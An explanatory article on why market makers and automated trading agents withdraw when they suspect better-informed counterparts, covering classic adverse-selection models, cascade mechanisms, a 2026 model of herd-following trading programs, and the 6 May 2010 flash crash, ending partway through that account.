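# Cascading withdrawal among AI agents that suspect a better-informed counterpart

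## Why a suspected better-informed trader makes others withdraw

Cascading withdrawal is one way a market, or any network of parties that deal with one another, stops working. A participant suspects that a counterpart has better information about the deal, and protects itself by trading less, offering worse terms or leaving. Its retreat gives others a reason to retreat, and this may continue until hardly anyone is left to deal with. The participants can be people, conventional trading programs or language-model agents (programs in which a large language model chooses the actions). Between 1970 and 1991, economists worked out most of the explanation for why a single participant retreats. They had used cars and stock exchanges in mind, but the same arithmetic applies to all these participants.

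Trading records usually show whether participants withdrew in such an episode. It is harder to establish whether they withdrew because they suspected a counterpart was better informed and, separately, whether one withdrawal caused the next, because participants can also leave a market after running out of money, hitting a risk limit or all reading the same bad news.

### The terms of a market

Most of the theory concerns the market maker, a participant that continuously offers to buy and to sell and earns the difference between the two prices. NYSE's *Market Makers in Financial Markets* quotes the US Securities and Exchange Commission's definition, which is also based on readiness to buy and sell at publicly quoted prices. The price at which a market maker buys is the bid, and the higher price at which it sells is the ask. The spread is the gap between the best bid and the best ask in the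 market. A customer pays roughly half of it, the half-spread, to trade immediately. With a bid of 99 and an ask of 101, someone who buys and immediately sells again loses 2, or 1 per trade. Depth is the quantity that customers can trade near the current price. A market with narrow spreads and large depth has high liquidity, meaning that people can trade quickly without moving the price.

A market maker can therefore withdraw by degrees. It can widen its spread, offer smaller quantities, or stop quoting.

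A trader may have several reasons to stop filling orders. *Market Microstructure*, a survey by Biais, Glosten and Spatt, distinguishes the cost of handling orders, the risk of holding unwanted inventory, and adverse selection, which is the loss from dealing mostly with those who accept because they know the deal is good for them. Traders call orders toxic flow when they tend to arrive just before the price moves against whoever fills them.

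Many exchanges also have circuit breakers, rules that automatically stop or limit activity when a measurement crosses a set threshold. According to *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a guide for investors, a fall in the S&P 500 share index of 7% or 13% from the previous day's close stops trading across the US market for 15 minutes, unless it comes at or after 3:25 p.m. A 20% fall stops trading for the rest of the day. Another rule, Limit Up-Limit Down, guards individual stocks against large, sudden price moves. The market-wide trigger depends only on how far the index has fallen, so it works the same way whether or not the fall began with suspicion.

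### From used cars to break-even quotes

The classic account of adverse selection, Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), supposes that sellers of used cars know the quality of their cars and buyers do not. In the paper's numerical example, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times that, so every car ought to change hands. But at a price of 2, the average car on offer has quality 1, and buyers will pay at most 1.5 for it. At 1.5, the owners of the best cars keep them, the average drops to 0.75, and buyers will pay no more than about 1.13. At any price, the cars on offer are worth only three quarters of that price to buyers, so nobody trades. Akerlof saw the same mechanism in medical insurance for people over 65, where each rise in the premium drives away healthier applicants and leaves a group that is more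 expensive to insure.

A market maker is in the buyer's position with every customer. In 1971 the writer Bagehot, whom *Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity* (2022) quotes, described the business as one in which gains from customers who merely need to trade must exceed losses to customers who know something. Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, turned this remark into a formula for the quotes. ("Specialist" was the New York Stock Exchange's name for its market makers.)

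In their model customers arrive one at a time and anonymously. Each may buy one unit at the ask, sell one unit at the bid, or leave. The market maker has no running costs and no fear of risk, so nothing except adverse selection can produce a spread. Suppose it sells a unit at the ask A. The purchase is itself news, because informed customers buy only when they believe the asset is worth more than A. The market maker must therefore compare A with the value it would expect after learning that someone had bought:

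A = E[V | the customer buys], and for the bid, B = E[V | the customer sells].

Here V is the asset's eventual value, and E[V | ...] is its average value given the event after the bar. If the ask were higher, a competing market maker could undercut it and still profit. If it were lower, the market maker would lose money on the average sale. At the break-even quotes, the market maker does not regret a trade after making it.

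The formula becomes plainer with two kinds of customer. Let q be the probability that a buyer is informed. The expected value after a purchase is then q times the informed buyers' estimate plus (1 − q) times the public estimate, and it follows that

half-spread = q × (informed buyers' estimate − public estimate).

So the half-spread is the chance of facing a better-informed agent multiplied by the size of its advantage. Glosten and Milgrom proved more generally that, other things equal, the ask rises and the bid falls when the ratio of informed to uninformed customers rises or when the informed customers' information improves. Because customers are anonymous, everyone pays the wider spread, including the uninformed.

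### Why a false suspicion works like a true one

The q in this formula is the market maker's own estimate, and the true number of informed customers does not enter the calculation. A trading program's "suspicion" can be just this estimate, or whatever the program uses in its place. Two market makers with the same estimate post the same quotes, even if one faces insiders and the other faces only people saving for retirement. *Price, Trade Size, and Information in Securities Markets* (Easley and O'Hara, 1987) credits earlier work with showing that the mere possibility of informed trading can cause a spread.

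Glosten and Milgrom assume that the market maker knows how often informed customers arrive, so in their model suspicion is correct on average. A market maker that overestimates the share of informed customers charges too much and earns a surplus from the customers who stay, but a competitor with a better estimate can take its business. A false suspicion would probably last longest where all market makers share it, or where it is strong enough to stop trade altogether, because there would be no transactions to reveal the mistake.

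An outside observer may be able to recognise the motive from prices. Glosten and Milgrom showed that a spread due purely to adverse selection leaves successive price changes uncorrelated, because each trade permanently moves the public estimate. A spread that covers costs makes prices bounce back and forth between bid and ask. The timing of withdrawals can also help identify the motive. Biais and colleagues report a 1993 finding by Lee, Mucklow and Ready that on the New York Stock Exchange depth falls and spreads widen around company earnings announcements, when some traders are likely to know more than others. This evidence supports the theory across many ordinary days, but it is much weaker for a single afternoon of violent price swings, when inventory risk and suspicion tend to rise together.

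### A worked illustration

The following numbers are illustrative. An asset will turn out to be worth 110 or 90 with equal chance, so the public estimate is 100. A share m of arriving customers know which value is correct. The others don't, but they have their own reasons to trade. Half want to buy and half want to sell. Each has a private limit on what they will pay to trade, and these limits are spread evenly from 0 to 6. The market maker sells at 100 + s and buys at 100 − s.

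An informed customer always trades and always wins. It buys at 100 + s something worth 110, or sells at 100 − s something worth 90, and either way the market maker loses 10 − s. An uninformed customer trades only if its private amount is at least s, which holds for a fraction 1 − s/6 of them, and on these trades the market maker earns s on average. To break even it needs

(1 − m)(1 − s/6)s = m(10 − s).

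Moving the term ms to the left-hand side and collecting gives

s(1 − (1 − m)s/6) = 10m.

The bracket is the fraction of arriving customers who trade. Dividing by it shows that s equals 10 times the share of these customers who are informed, which is the Glosten-Milgrom rule again. But that share depends on s, because a wider spread drives uninformed customers away.

When m = 10%, a half-spread of 1 would be enough if everybody traded. But at 1, a sixth of the uninformed customers leave, the informed share among those who remain rises to 11.8%, and the market maker needs 1.18. That drives out a few more, which raises the share to 12.1% and the half-spread to 1.21. The adjustments shrink quickly, and the half-spread settles at about 1.2, with a fifth of the uninformed customers gone.

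| Suspected informed share (m) | Break-even half-spread (s) | Uninformed customers who leave | Informed share among those who trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 9% | 5% |
| 10% | 1.2 | 20% | 12% |
| 15% | 2.2 | 36% | 22% |
| 18% | 3.2 | 53% | 32% |
| 19% | none | all | only informed customers remain |

At 19% the same procedure never settles. The half-spread rises from 1.9 to 2.6, 2.9 and 3.1, with the steps shrinking until it is near 3.7. Then the steps grow again, and the eighteenth quote is above 6, where no uninformed customer has a reason to trade. The equation has no solution here, because even at the least bad half-spread, about 3.7, the market maker would lose roughly 0.05 for every customer who arrives.

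The breakdown threshold is the level of suspected informed trading above which no price keeps both sides in the market. Here it is 18.4%. The share of uninformed customers who trade drops from 39% just below the threshold to zero just above it. A market maker that raised its estimate of informed trading from 10% to 15% would charge more, but one that raised it from 15% to 19% would stop trading, even if the true share were only 5%.

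The threshold also falls when the asset's possible values are further apart. In this set-up, a break-even quote exists only while m(1 − m) is no larger than the highest private amount divided by four times the informed customers' advantage, which is 6/40, or 0.15. If the asset could be worth 120 or 80 instead, the advantage would double and the threshold would drop to about 8%. A market that worked with 10% informed customers in calm conditions would then close, even though nobody had become more suspicious.

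*Axiomatic Market Making* (Feys, 2025) reaches a similar boundary by a different method, starting from conditions that a sensible quoting rule should satisfy. The half-spread it derives has two parts, both multiplied by volatility. One part grows with the informed fraction, and the other grows as trades become rarer, because the market maker has to hold its inventory for longer. Trade stops when the spread exceeds the most that the market can sustain. High volatility, a surge of informed orders or a shortage of ordinary customers can each cause this, so a frozen market is only weak evidence by itself that its market makers feared better-informed traders.

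### What the older breakdown results add

Glosten and Milgrom had already noticed that their market could shut. In one of their examples, 30% of arriving customers are informed, and the market maker has a workable bid but no break-even ask, so customers can sell but not buy. They also explained why a closed market tends to stay closed. Trades reveal private information through the public price. When trade stops, the informed keep their advantage, and the next quotes may have to be worse than if trade had continued. Trading resumes only after the informed leave or their information comes out some other way. This suggests hysteresis, in which a lost state returns only after conditions become better than they were when it was lost.

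They attribute part of the trouble to the requirement that a competitive market maker break even on each trade. Glosten (1989) argued in *Insider Trading, Liquidity, and the Role of the Monopolist Specialist* that a monopolist can average its profits across trades, and so keeps the market more liquid when there is extensive trading on private information. This requires some profitable trades to offset the losing ones. The illustration has none, because it has only one trade size and one moment, so a monopolist facing 19% informed customers would close just as a competitor would. Closing is still wasteful, because it avoids a loss of 0.05 per arrival but shuts out uninformed customers who, after paying a half-spread of 3.7, would together have gained about 0.36 per arrival.

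Bhattacharya and Spiegel (1991), in *Insiders, Outsiders, and Market Breakdowns*, model an informed trader who also wants to trade to reduce her risk. Outsiders refuse to deal with her once her informational motive outweighs her hedging motive, whether trading strategies are simple or complicated. In a related model by Biais and colleagues, the insider's trading shrinks gradually towards zero as private information comes to account for half of the variation in her willingness to trade. Whether trading stops suddenly or gradually therefore depends on the details of the model, and the sudden stop in the illustration is one of several possibilities.

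In all these models, uninformed traders respond to the price. Some other well-known models include "noise traders", who buy and sell fixed amounts at any price. Biais and colleagues point out that such a market can never close, because the market maker can always charge the noise traders enough to cover its losses. The assumption is convenient, but it rules out the withdrawal discussed here. Models in which customers can leave seem a better guide to a network of agents that are free to go elsewhere. Uninformed traders may also become informed. Olivier (2026), in *Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde*, studies hedgers who can choose to acquire information and finds that the gains from trade are lower when they do.

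### The no-trade theorem, and why trade survives

A stronger result holds when traders have no reason to trade except new information. *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (Milgrom and Stokey, 1982) considers traders who have already made every mutually beneficial exchange and then receive private information. None of them likes risk, and they agree on how to interpret evidence even if their opinions about the asset differ. It is also common knowledge that any proposed trade is acceptable to all, meaning that each trader knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Under these conditions no trade can make anybody better off, and if the traders strictly dislike risk they do not trade at all. This is because the only remaining motive is the hope of a favourable bet, and the other side's willingness to take the bet is evidence that it is unfavourable.

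In their example, two people consider an even one-dollar bet on an event, and a hidden number from 1 to 5 gives evidence about it. The number is 3. The first person knows only that it is 3 or 4, and gives the event a two-thirds chance. The second knows only that it is 2 or 3, and gives the event a one-third chance. If each considers only their own evidence, both accept the bet.

But suppose the first person had seen "1 or 2". The second person would recognise a 1 and refuse, because a 1 makes the event very likely. So if the second person accepted, the number would have to be 2, at which the first person loses three times out of four. The first person should therefore refuse on seeing "1 or 2". By the same logic, the second should refuse on seeing "4 or 5". That leaves 3 as the only number at which both could accept, and the chances there are even, so the bet ends if either person dislikes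 risk at all.

Real markets trade constantly, mainly because the theorem's starting condition doesn't hold. People retire, lose jobs, come into money or need to shed a risk, and will pay something to trade regardless of what the asset is worth. Glosten and Milgrom built such needs into their model because the theorem implies that, without them, the spread would be wide enough to stop all trade. In the illustration, these needs are the private amounts between 0 and 6, and the breakdown threshold shrinks towards zero as the upper limit does. People also reason less thoroughly than the theorem requires, as the two naive bettors did. An agent that infers everything it can from a counterpart's "yes" would refuse deals that a less careful agent accepts.

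Li and Deng (2025), in *Will AI Trade?*, revisit the theorem for AI agents with limited computing power, but they use "trade" to mean that two players fail to settle into a stable pair of strategies. Their result does not bear on whether such agents would exchange assets.

### Cascades, customers and rivals

Everything so far can happen with a single market maker. The successive quotes in the illustration are steps in a calculation, and a program that solves the equation goes straight to the last one. An observer would see one participant widen its quotes or leave. Each uninformed customer who departs worsens the terms for the others, but this feedback occurs only through that one participant's prices.

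A cascade is a sequence in which each withdrawal gives others a reason to withdraw. Many withdrawals together don't prove that one occurred. If ten market makers read the same alarming report and each concludes that 19% of its customers are informed, all ten leave at once without influencing one another. Evidence of a cascade must show that the second market maker would have stayed if the first had. Biais and colleagues report that on the Paris stock exchange, the cancellation of the best offer was often followed very quickly by another cancellation on the same side. They interpret this as market makers reacting to one another's revisions, but market makers who noticed the same news at slightly different speeds could produce the same pattern.

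Still, one market maker's actions could plausibly influence another's. According to the survey, how often one market maker reviews its quotes affects the adverse selection its competitors face. When one revises its quotes promptly, informed traders are left to pick off the others' outdated offers.

Through that channel, the better-informed agent can also be a rival rather than a customer. An informed rival competes with the market maker for customers instead of trading against its quotes, and can cause it losses even when no customer is informed. Suppose, in the illustration, that an uninformed market maker quotes 98.8 and 101.2 while a rival knows that the asset is worth 110. The rival bids 98.9 and takes every customer who wants to sell. It makes no offer to sell below 110, so every customer who wants to buy goes to the uninformed market maker, which loses 8.8 each time. If the asset is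 worth 90, the same happens in reverse.

A market maker can protect itself from informed customers by widening its spread, because what it earns from the remaining uninformed customers covers its losses. If a rival market maker is better informed, a wider spread only makes each loss smaller, because the rival has taken all the trades that would have covered them. Unless the market maker can infer what the rival knows from the rival's prices, it is safest to stop quoting. The market then stays open, but traders can deal only with the rival.

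## How separate withdrawals become a collapse

One market maker's departure need not harm its competitors, and may even help them by sending them its customers. A cascade happens only if departures make staying less attractive for those who remain. Economists have described three ways this can happen: losses combined with borrowing limits, the fear of being last to sell, and the loss of prices from which others learn. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, 2026) adds a model of trading programs in which each market maker's presence makes the others' business more profitable, so each departure gives the others more reason to leave. None of these accounts requires anyone to suspect a better-informed counterpart, so they can explain how a withdrawal spreads whatever its cause.

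### Losses and borrowing limits

Market makers and other professional traders buy largely with borrowed money. The lender takes the asset as security but lends less than its price, and the trader must cover the difference, called the margin, from its own capital. Brunnermeier and Pedersen's *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity* (2009) models speculators who buy when customers want to sell, then hold the asset until other customers want to buy. A speculator's total margin across all its positions cannot exceed its capital.

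This limit produces two feedback loops. In a loss spiral, speculators who already own the asset lose capital when its price falls, so they have to sell, and their sales push the price down further. In a margin spiral, lenders react to the price swing by demanding larger margins, so the same capital supports a smaller position. When both operate, the total effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects.

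Whether margins rise depends on what lenders know. A lender that knows the asset is temporarily underpriced can accept a smaller margin, because the expected rebound makes the loan safer. A lender that sees only prices can't tell a shortage of buyers from bad news about the asset, so it treats the fall as a sign of greater risk and raises the margin.

In the paper's numerical example, an asset that last traded at 130 is now worth 120. Customers would like to sell 30 units at that price, and the speculators have capital of 900. The lenders see only prices, and the margin they demand per unit is approximately

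2.326 × (10 + 0.3 × the size of the price change).

At 120 this comes to about 30, just enough for the speculators to buy everything on offer. Now suppose they lose 150 in an unrelated business. Their remaining 750 supports only about 25 units, and the price has to fall. But at 110 the margin is 37, so they can buy only 20 units, while customers still want to sell about 28. A lower price would normally close the gap between what customers want to sell and what speculators can buy, but here it has widened it. The market can settle only at a much lower price, where customers are less eager to sell and lenders begin to believe that the asset is merely short of buyers.

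The crash of October 1987 fits parts of this account well. Brunnermeier and Pedersen quote the Securities and Exchange Commission's finding that thirteen of the New York Stock Exchange's specialist units had no buying power left at the end of 19 October. One bank raised its margin for all specialists from 25% to 30%, and the margin on an S&P 500 futures contract rose from $5,000 to $15,000. This is direct evidence that market makers could no longer buy because they lacked money. The evidence that one firm's retreat caused another's is weaker, because the fall in share prices reduced every firm's capital at the same time.

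### The fear of being last to sell

A trader with plenty of capital may still leave because it expects others to. *Liquidity Black Holes* (Morris and Shin, 2004) models short-term traders, each with a loss limit known only to that trader. Cautious long-term investors buy from them only at ever lower prices. Once the price nears the loss limits, each sale makes selling more attractive to the remaining traders, much as in a bank run.

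Suppose ten traders each hold one unit of an asset that everyone knows will be worth 100 next week. It trades at 98 today, each unit sold lowers the price by 1, and every trader must sell if the price reaches 92. If they all wait, each gains 2. But if six sell, the price falls to 92 and the other four have to sell at that price or lower. A trader who expects six others to sell should therefore try to sell before them, even though nobody has learned anything bad about the asset.

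Both outcomes in this illustration are self-fulfilling, so it does not determine when the run will begin. Morris and Shin obtain a single trigger point by assuming that each trader knows only its own limit. A trader very close to its limit will sell whatever the others do. A trader with slightly more room knows that other traders' limits are probably close to its own, so it expects some of them to sell and may therefore sell too. The same reasoning applies to traders with progressively more room, up to the one for whom waiting is just worthwhile.

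In this model one sale does cause the next, and the traders fear each other's limits. Morris and Shin expect prices to trace a sharp V, falling as traders sell and recovering once the selling ends. The recovery is evidence against the view that sellers had correct bad news, which would have kept the price down. It does not rule out that they sold on a false suspicion that the market later corrected.

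### The loss of prices from which others learn

Market makers often use the prices of related assets to estimate what their own is worth. For instance, a market maker in one oil company's shares will watch the share price of another oil company. *Illiquidity Contagion and Liquidity Crashes* (Cespa and Foucault, 2014) shows that this habit can connect withdrawals in different markets.

Suppose market makers in asset Y offer less liquidity. Ordinary orders now move Y's price more, so its changes reflect less news and more noise. Market makers in asset X, who use Y's price as a guide, become less certain what X is worth and also offer less liquidity. X's price then becomes noisier, so market makers in Y learn less from it and cut back again. Cespa and Foucault find that a small loss of liquidity in one asset can lead to a very large loss of both liquidity and information.

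This link is the closest of the three to the fear of better-informed customers. A market maker that has lost a source of information may be at a greater disadvantage to customers who have other sources, and it should then quote a wider spread under the break-even rule. But the loop does not depend on this disadvantage, because uncertainty alone makes the asset riskier to hold.

Share prices provide some evidence for the mechanism. *Price and Liquidity Spillovers during Fire Sale Episodes* examines US shares that mutual funds had to sell in a hurry. Their prices fall and later recover. Shares of economically similar companies follow the same pattern at about a fifth of the size, and their liquidity also deteriorates. Neither shared funding problems nor hedging by liquidity providers explains the effect, and the study concludes that traders were learning from the distorted prices. This is better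 evidence that one market affects another than two simultaneous falls would be, because the initial selling came from the funds' own difficulties. But an effect that shrinks to about a fifth of its size as it spreads would fade instead of growing into a collapse.

### A herd of trading programs

Aldridge's model, published in November 2026, begins with an automated market maker, a program that sets prices by a fixed formula and never stops quoting. It holds a pool of two assets and keeps the product of their quantities constant. If the pool contains 100 units of each, a trader who deposits 1 unit of the first asset can take out about 0.99 units of the second, and the second asset's price rises by about 2%. Aldridge writes λ for the price change that one unit of net orders causes.

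Herd-followers, with total size h, buy after a price rise and sell after a fall. Their designers reward them for positions that match the recent trend, and Aldridge proves that a large enough reward makes this their best choice even if it loses money. Other traders, with total size α, do the opposite. Each period's return is then

return = β × (direction of the last move) + news, where β = λ(h − α).

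The direction is +1 after a rise and −1 after a fall. News is equally likely to be good or bad and has typical size s (which no longer denotes the half-spread). Moves tend to continue if β is positive, which means the herd dominates, and to reverse if β is negative.

A market of herd-followers can be compared with an equal-sized market of their opposites. In the herd's market, β adds to the news after a rise and subtracts from it after a fall, while in the other market it subtracts after a rise and adds after a fall. Rises and falls are equally common, so in both markets half of all returns are news plus the same amount and half are news minus that amount. The two markets are therefore equally volatile and have large losses equally often. They also have the same volume, because the same number of traders trade one unit each per period.

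The two markets differ only in the order of their returns, so a rule that limits volatility or volume would treat them alike. When the feedback is as large as typical news, the price in the herd's market moves the same way twice in a row 84% of the time, and a run of falling prices lasts 6.3 periods on average. In the stabilising market, those figures are 16% and 1.2 periods.

The order of the returns also supplies a simple test. An observer counts how often the price repeats its previous direction, and concludes that the herd dominates if this happens more than half of the time. If the news follows a normal distribution and the feedback is no larger than s, Aldridge proves that the test errs with probability at most δ when the number of periods is at least

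9 × (s/β)² × ln(1/δ).

For feedback of 0.3 times the size of news and an error of 5%, this is 9 × 11.1 × 3.0, or about 300 periods. That guarantee is cautious. A herd of this strength repeats the price's direction 62% of the time, and a normal approximation suggests that about 46 periods would be enough. Aldridge also proves that no test could work with fewer than 9 periods in this case. The required sample grows quickly as the feedback weakens. At 0.1 times the size of news, the guarantee requires about 2,700 periods, or nearly four months of hourly prices, and the population of traders may well change in that time. The test also identifies only how trading affects prices, and does not show why anyone trades or has stopped trading.

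### Why profit-seeking traders join the herd

Aldridge has so far assumed that some traders oppose the herd, and next asks whether any trader would choose to. A trader can ride the herd, opening a position in the direction of the last move and closing it one period later, or lean against it by taking the opposite position. Either way, it pays a fee κ to open and close the position.

Riding earns λhP − κ, where P is the probability that the price repeats its direction. A rider buys alongside the herd and, if the trend continues, sells while the herd is buying again. The riders' own effect on the price cancels out on average, because closing a position reverses the price change that opening it caused. A leaner holds the opposite position and earns −λhP − κ, which is negative even when the fee κ is zero, so no profit-seeking trader in this market leans against the herd.

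Riding also becomes more attractive as more traders do it, because riders make new trends more likely to continue. Aldridge sets λ = s = 1, h = 0.3 and κ = 0.2, and caps the capital that can ride at 1. Before the fee, a lone rider would earn 0.185, which is too little to make a profit. If everybody rides, each earns 0.216 before the fee and makes a profit. The tipping point comes when about 0.21 of the capital is riding. In simulations with learning traders, a population that began with 15% riders ended with 0.9%, while one that began with 40% ended with 98%. Falling runs lasted 2.62 periods with the herd alone and 3.59 with all the riders.

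### When the market makers leave

To this market Aldridge adds competing market makers who trade alongside the pool. They take the other side of a share σ of the herd's orders, hold the resulting position for one period and then unwind it. Their position is the same as a leaner's, but they earn a spread φ on each unit where the leaner pays a fee. Their effect on prices is that of riders in reverse, so everything depends on a net index,

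z = w − σh,

where w is the capital of the riders and σh is the amount of herd trading that the market makers absorb. The probability that the price repeats its direction becomes

P(z) = b / (1 − a + b), with a = Φ(λh/s) and b = Φ(λ(h + 2z)/s).

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, a is the chance that an established trend continues for another period, and b is the chance that the price continues in a new direction after a reversal. Only b depends on z. After a reversal, riders close their old positions and open new ones in the opposite direction, which pushes the price twice. In an established trend, their opening and closing orders cancel out. The market makers can therefore dampen the start of a trend but not one already under way.

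A market maker who has sold to the herd loses when the price goes on rising. Its average loss per unit is λhP(z), so it leaves when

λhP(z) > φ.

In Aldridge's example λ and s are again 1, h is 0.3, φ is 0.2, and the market makers can absorb all of the herd's orders (σ = 1). They leave once 0.3 × P exceeds 0.2, or when P exceeds two thirds. Since a is 0.618, this happens when b reaches 0.764, which occurs when z is 0.21. With all the market makers present, z is w − 0.3, so they leave when rider capital reaches 0.51. Once they have left, z is w, and returning becomes profitable only when rider capital falls below 0.21. This is hysteresis, and the gap between the two thresholds equals the amount of herd trading that the market makers had absorbed.

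The values below come from the same formulas. Profits are per unit absorbed, and the fourth column gives the profit one returning market maker would earn if all the others stayed away.

| Rider capital (w) | Profit, all market makers present | Expected falling run, all present | Profit from returning alone | Expected falling run, all absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 2.00 | 0.015 | 2.62 |
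| 0.2 | 0.024 | 2.41 | 0.001 | 2.98 |
| 0.3 | 0.015 | 2.62 | −0.004 | 3.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 2.98 | −0.011 | 3.36 |
| 0.6 | −0.004 | 3.14 | −0.013 | 3.44 |

At the exit point, the expected run of falling prices jumps by about an eighth, from 3.00 to 3.37 periods. That is modest for something Aldridge calls a collapse. Trading continues because the automated pool keeps quoting, but the market makers' additional liquidity disappears all at once. When Aldridge simulated market makers who learn gradually, they left at a rider capital of about 0.6 and came back at about 0.1, so an observer would see a wider gap between exit and return than the formula gives.

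Whether the departure is a cascade depends on the level of rider capital. Just above 0.51, each market maker would lose money even if all the others stayed, so they leave for a common reason and not because others have left. Between 0.21 and 0.51, one exit can lead to another. At a rider capital of 0.4, for example, market makers earn about 0.007 per unit as long as all of them are present. If a little over a third of their capacity disappears, for whatever reason, those who remain start to lose money and have good reason to leave too. A false alarm about informed customers would be enough to start this. The market makers who believed it would leave by mistake, and the others would then leave because of real losses. Discovering the mistake would not bring them back, because anyone who returned alone would lose money.

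In Glosten and Milgrom's model, a closed market tends to stay closed because private information no longer reaches the public price. This case involves no private information, and the market makers stay away because each needs the others to participate.

### Rebates and fees

Some exchanges use maker-taker pricing, in which a trader who accepts an existing offer pays a fee and the exchange gives part of it to whoever made the offer as a rebate. In Aldridge's model, a rebate raises φ, so market makers can bear a larger loss on their positions and both thresholds rise. If φ rises from 0.20 to 0.21 in the example, the market makers stay until rider capital reaches 0.77 and return when it falls below 0.47. The gap between the thresholds is still 0.3, but the market can withstand many more riders and recovers from a collapse sooner.

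A uniform fee makes riding unprofitable if it is high enough. In the earlier example without market makers, any fee above 0.216 would remove the riders. But a fee cannot make leaning against the herd profitable, because a leaner already loses 0.185 per unit when there is no fee and no rider, and the fee adds to that loss. Somebody has to subsidize trades that oppose the herd. A fee charged to riders but not to market makers can also help. With the riders gone and the market makers still present, falling runs average 2.00 periods, shorter than with the herd alone.

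These results depend heavily on φ being fixed. Aldridge's market makers can reduce the share of orders they absorb or leave, but they cannot quote a wider spread, which is the usual first response to losses. In the example, the probability b cannot exceed 1, so the average loss cannot exceed 0.217 per unit, and a market maker that earned 0.22 per unit would stay however many riders arrived. The herd-followers would apparently pay that much, since, like noise traders, they trade the same amounts at any cost. If customers could refuse, market makers would have less room to widen their spreads, and a fee intended for riders might also drive away the ordinary customers who provide market makers' income.

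### How far the model applies

The riders in this model are no better informed about the asset's value than anyone else. They predict what the herd will do from the last price move, which is public. Market makers leave because of losses they can calculate, without suspecting anybody. But the herd's orders are still toxic flow, and a market maker that estimated the share of informed customers from its own losses would probably conclude that it faced many of them.

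The model also has no price from outside the pool. Aldridge notes that traders who compare the pool with another market would provide some of the opposition to the herd that the model lacks, because they profit from closing the gap between the two prices.

Data on real prices offer little support so far. *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, a companion study by Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026), reports variance ratios for hourly prices of the cryptocurrencies AAVE, ETC and SUI from March 2024 to February 2026. The ratio divides the variance of two-hour returns by twice the variance of one-hour returns. It exceeds 1 when moves tend to continue and is below 1 when they tend to reverse. The three ratios lie between 1.010 and 1.017, and none differs significantly from 1. In Aldridge's model, a herd as strong as the one in the example would by itself produce a ratio of about 1.23.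 Over the full sample, these markets show no net feedback at the hourly scale.

Large falls cluster. Runs of hours with losses above 2% last 1.09 to 1.13 hours on average, compared with 1.02 to 1.04 if hours were independent. The companion study attributes this to volatility, which stays high for a while after it rises. Because the model rules out such clustering by assumption, an observer who blamed long runs of large falls on a herd could easily be wrong.

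The study also used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, to train three types of trading program: a cautious profit-seeker, a manipulator rewarded for rapid trading, and a herd-follower. The herd-followers had the most frequent spells of heavy loss, but also the shortest. According to Aldridge, the spells were short because herd-followers sell half of a full position after each fall and so leave the market within two periods. If anything, this makes herding look less dangerous than it is, because in the model the same sales prolong the fall for everyone else. The experiment could not show that effect because each program trained alone, its trades did not move prices, and there were no market makers. The pilot results also rest on a single training run for each configuration.

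An average over two years could also hide a short collapse. On 10 October 2025, between 21:00 and 22:00 UTC, AAVE lost 15%, SUI 25% and ETC 32%, the worst hour for all three. Hourly prices cannot show whether market makers left during that hour, or in what order.

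## The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Investigators of the US crash of 6 May 2010 could examine individual trades, not just hourly prices, and interview the firms that had made them. That afternoon the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%, then quickly recovered much of the loss. It closed down 348 points, as MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reported. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees US futures markets, investigated together and released preliminary findings on 18 May and their main report on 30 September. Both are available through the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

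The regulators found two liquidity crises, one in S&P 500 index futures and the other in individual shares and funds. Many of the worst prices for shares and funds came after the futures had begun to recover.

### The fall in futures

The E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500. It trades only on the electronic platform of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), and in May 2010 one contract represented about $55,000 of shares. SPY is a fund that follows the same index, and its shares trade on stock exchanges. Cross-market arbitrageurs keep the two prices in line by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other.

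Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt. By 2:30 p.m. New York time, before the large sale for which the day is known, the Dow was down about 2.5%. Waiting buy orders in the E-mini had fallen by more than half, from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion, and those in SPY had fallen from about $275 million to $220 million.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company, which Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* names as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. In an earlier sale, the company had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts, using manual trading and programs that also considered price and time. This time the whole sale took about 20 minutes.

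The program treated high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more, but depth was falling as volume rose. According to CME Group, which owns the exchange, traders exchanged about 74,000 contracts between 2:30 and 2:35 and 276,000 between 2:45 and 2:50. Nine percent of those amounts is about 6,600 and 25,000 contracts. Much of the extra volume came from high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell rapidly and seldom hold a large position for long. Contracts that they passed among themselves counted as volume, which made the program sell faster.

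High-frequency traders were probably among the first buyers. They accumulated about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44, while the price fell about 3%. Arbitrageurs bought the cheaper futures and sold SPY or baskets of shares, which carried the fall into the stock market. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts, almost half of all volume, yet added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The price dropped another 1.7% to its low of 1,056. Buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the morning's depth.

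### The five-second pause

At 2:45:28 a CME safeguard called Stop Logic halted trading in the E-mini for five seconds. It is designed to interrupt chains of stop orders, which are instructions to sell automatically once the price falls to a chosen level. One stop order can push the price down to the level that activates the next. Stop Logic was triggered in the E-mini when such a chain would have moved the price by more than 6 index points, or about 0.6%. During the pause, traders could submit, change and cancel orders, but no trades could take place. An auction then set a single price at which trading restarted.

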